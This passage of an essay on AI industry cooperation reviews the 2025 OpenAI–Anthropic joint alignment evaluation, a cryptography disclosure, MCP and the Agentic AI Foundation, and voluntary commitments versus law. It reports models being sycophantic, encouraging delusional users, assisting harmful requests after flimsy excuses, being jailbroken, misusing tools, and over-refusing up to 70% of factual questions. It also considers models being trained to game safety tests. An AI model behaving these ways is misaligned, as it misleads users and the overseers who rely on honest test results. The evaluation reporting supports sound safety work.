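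Ostrom's colleagues also found no group that punished a breach by ending cooperation forever, as the firms do in the simple version of the repeated game. The groups started with small penalties, and developers could do the same. If one company tested a model for 20 days instead of the agreed 30, its rivals could cut their next test to 20 days instead of abandoning testing. That would leave room to recover from a mistake or a misunderstanding, although an agreement to match one another's delays might be an antitrust problem.

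Communication is the other difficulty. The standard prediction that users would fail to cooperate was largely accurate where they didn't know each other and couldn't communicate effectively, and so couldn't develop agreements or penalties. The leaders of the AI companies know each other, but they can't speak freely about release dates, which an agreement on restraint would have to cover.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did as a pair

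Two companies can sometimes cooperate without a committee. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each relaxed some of its models' external safety filters so that the tests would measure the models themselves. To catch serious misunderstandings, they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent invented difficult situations and played the user in long conversations. Another AI model scored the results, usually with no indication of which model was being tested.

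No model from OpenAI or Anthropic appeared egregiously misaligned in the tests. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, sometimes after only a flimsy excuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and in extreme cases models encouraged users who seemed delusional.

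OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. These two models were the best of those tested at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. They also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for false statements, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published results in which the other's models beat its own, which makes the exercise more credible. The numbers are less reliable than the broad findings. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the setup was unfamiliar. OpenAI had developed some of its tests by attacking its own models, so those tests may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude.

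It is hard to show that the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in early August, was better on sycophancy and misuse, but said the company was already working on both. Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, had also improved on misuse. Bowman and colleagues credit the exercise with revealing limitations in Anthropic's models and improving its tests.

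Anthropic's researchers expected joint exercises with other companies to remain a small part of the company's safety testing because they take a lot of organizing. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. OpenAI thought more standardized testing software would make another round easier. An advisory body could supply that software. Without it, each pair of companies would need its own arrangements, and six companies make 15 pairs.

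On 5 December 2026 the same two companies cooperated on a more urgent problem. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to OpenAI's text of their joint statement, both told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop cryptographic attacks. Both also now plan to switch their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away.

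Three of the five conditions hold for that switch: each company protects itself by switching, a break-in at either would hurt confidence in both, and the government is watching. A wider coalition including Apple, Google, Oracle and Cloudflare also called for faster adoption, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. By the middle of 2027, outsiders can check whether the two companies met their date.

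The companies seem to have been less willing to stop the research itself. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to suspend it, but they appear to be continuing. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may well be right about cryptography, where defenders need time to prepare, but any developer could make the same argument against any pause.

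### Why companies adopt a shared protocol

Rivals cooperate much more readily in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. It manages open standards for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*, Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed an agent framework called goose.

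Before MCP, developers had to build a separate connection for every combination of model and tool. With six model platforms and 1,000 tools, that could mean 6,000 connections. With a common protocol, each platform and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 1,006 implementations. A toolmaker that adopts the protocol can reach every platform, but loses that access if it leaves. Software that departs too far from the protocol fails to connect, so nobody has to detect or punish the departure.

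The Sociable reported more than 110 million monthly downloads of MCP and support from every major AI platform. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but adoption is clearly wide. The foundation grew from 146 members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) to 305 in October, according to a later announcement. Its members include the Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group, while the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members.

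The foundation isn't responsible for all of this, because Anthropic released MCP a year before the foundation existed. The foundation adds shared control. A company may hesitate to build its products on a protocol that a competitor can change at will, but it will be less worried if a neutral organization looks after the protocol. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, argued in its May announcement that companies were choosing open standards because "fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale".

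The need for compatibility gives developers a reason to follow a shared protocol, but not the same reason to make their tools safe. A tool can follow MCP perfectly and still leak its users' passwords. The program that the Agentic AI Foundation announced for an April 2026 conference included separate sessions on testing whether software conforms to MCP and on attacks against systems that use it.

Some safety practices could benefit from the same incentive if developers built them into the protocol. Gilbert noted in October that members were asking how agents prove their identity and who is accountable when an agent acts for somebody. If tools refused to connect to an agent that couldn't prove whom it was acting for, developers would add the proof to keep their products working. The incentive won't help with a practice such as delaying a model's release, because a model released early connects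 just as well.

### Applying the conditions to three tasks

Sharing information about jailbreaks meets the conditions on private gain and shared harm, and it doesn't require every developer to join. It does less well on visibility, because members can't tell whether a silent company has found nothing or is withholding a discovery. Counting the warnings each member sends would at least show which members never send any.

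Sharing a discovery is harder when it concerns what a new model can do. The cryptography case is mildly encouraging, because two rivals disclosed that their unreleased models had found something serious. But they told the government before the public and held back the details, and their statement doesn't mention exchanging methods with each other. Developers may do better to send such warnings to a government office than to a committee of competitors.

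A common testing standard poses two separate problems, agreeing on a format and running the test honestly. Agreeing on a format is like agreeing on MCP, since everyone saves effort and gets results that others can compare. The joint tests of 2025 showed how much trouble different software can cause. But even with an agreed format, a company could run the test ten times and publish the best result, or train a model to do well on it, and the model would work normally for customers either way.

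Outside testers can deal with much of this, particularly if they keep some of the questions secret. Customers or insurers could give companies a reason to take part by asking for the results. The main developers don't all have to join at the start, because a standard that large customers want becomes more attractive as others adopt it. Advice therefore has a good chance of settling the format, but is much less likely to make companies report a bad result.

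Restraint meets the fewest conditions. A developer that waits usually falls behind, its rivals can't easily see when it trains a model, and the law is more likely to punish developers for agreeing to a delay than for breaking that agreement. Coverage would probably be poor too, without Meta or the Chinese developers.

Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman added that OpenAI was being open about its pretraining progress, which would help rivals see whether it was keeping to a limit. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

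Wang's warning doesn't commit Meta to waiting for anyone, and in the chemical industry shared worry alone changed little. Among the older cases, only the Basel Committee got competitors to accept a lasting limit on their business, and it succeeded because governments imposed the limit on every bank they supervised. The nuclear utilities accepted expensive inspections, but at first they weren't competing for customers.

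### Whether weak bodies delay law or prepare it

Critics worry that voluntary arrangements make legislation look unnecessary. A politician who doesn't want to regulate can point to a signing ceremony, and the companies can ask for time to show results. Supporters reply that legislators need tested practices to copy, and that companies can develop them faster than an agency.

The 2026 White House accord fits the critics' account fairly well because it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted. But Donald Trump had already opposed new AI safety rules, so the accord may not have delayed anything. A better example of delay is the White House's instruction to find an industry consensus on a standards body first, because the companies' failure to agree then gave the government a reason to wait.

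The 2023 commitments fit the supporters' account better. When the Biden administration announced them, it was already developing an executive order and planned to pursue legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The order followed about three months later, but Congress never passed the legislation. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the order as building on the commitments. The commitments didn't stop the order, though officials might have written much the same order without them.

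California's SB 53 is stronger evidence, because the law cites developers' existing frameworks as an industry practice. The older industries, nuclear power and chemicals, also show little sign of delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules while INPO was getting started, and government rules for chemical companies came to match most of Responsible Care's codes. Both industries might have faced stricter rules without their own programs, but nobody can observe that.

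Voluntary practice seems to affect a law's contents more clearly than its timing. SB 53, for example, left companies as free to choose what went into their frameworks as the Seoul pledge had. Legislators who copy an existing practice get a rule that companies can follow, but they may also copy its weaknesses. An industry body that wants a mild law could do better by offering a mild standard than by opposing legislation.

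Legislators have had almost no examples of restraint to copy. Anthropic's experiment with 14-day waits could help a little, since the law Dario Amodei has proposed might require longer ones. If Anthropic published what it lost by waiting and what its staff found during the 14 days, legislators would have some evidence about whether a longer wait was worth it.
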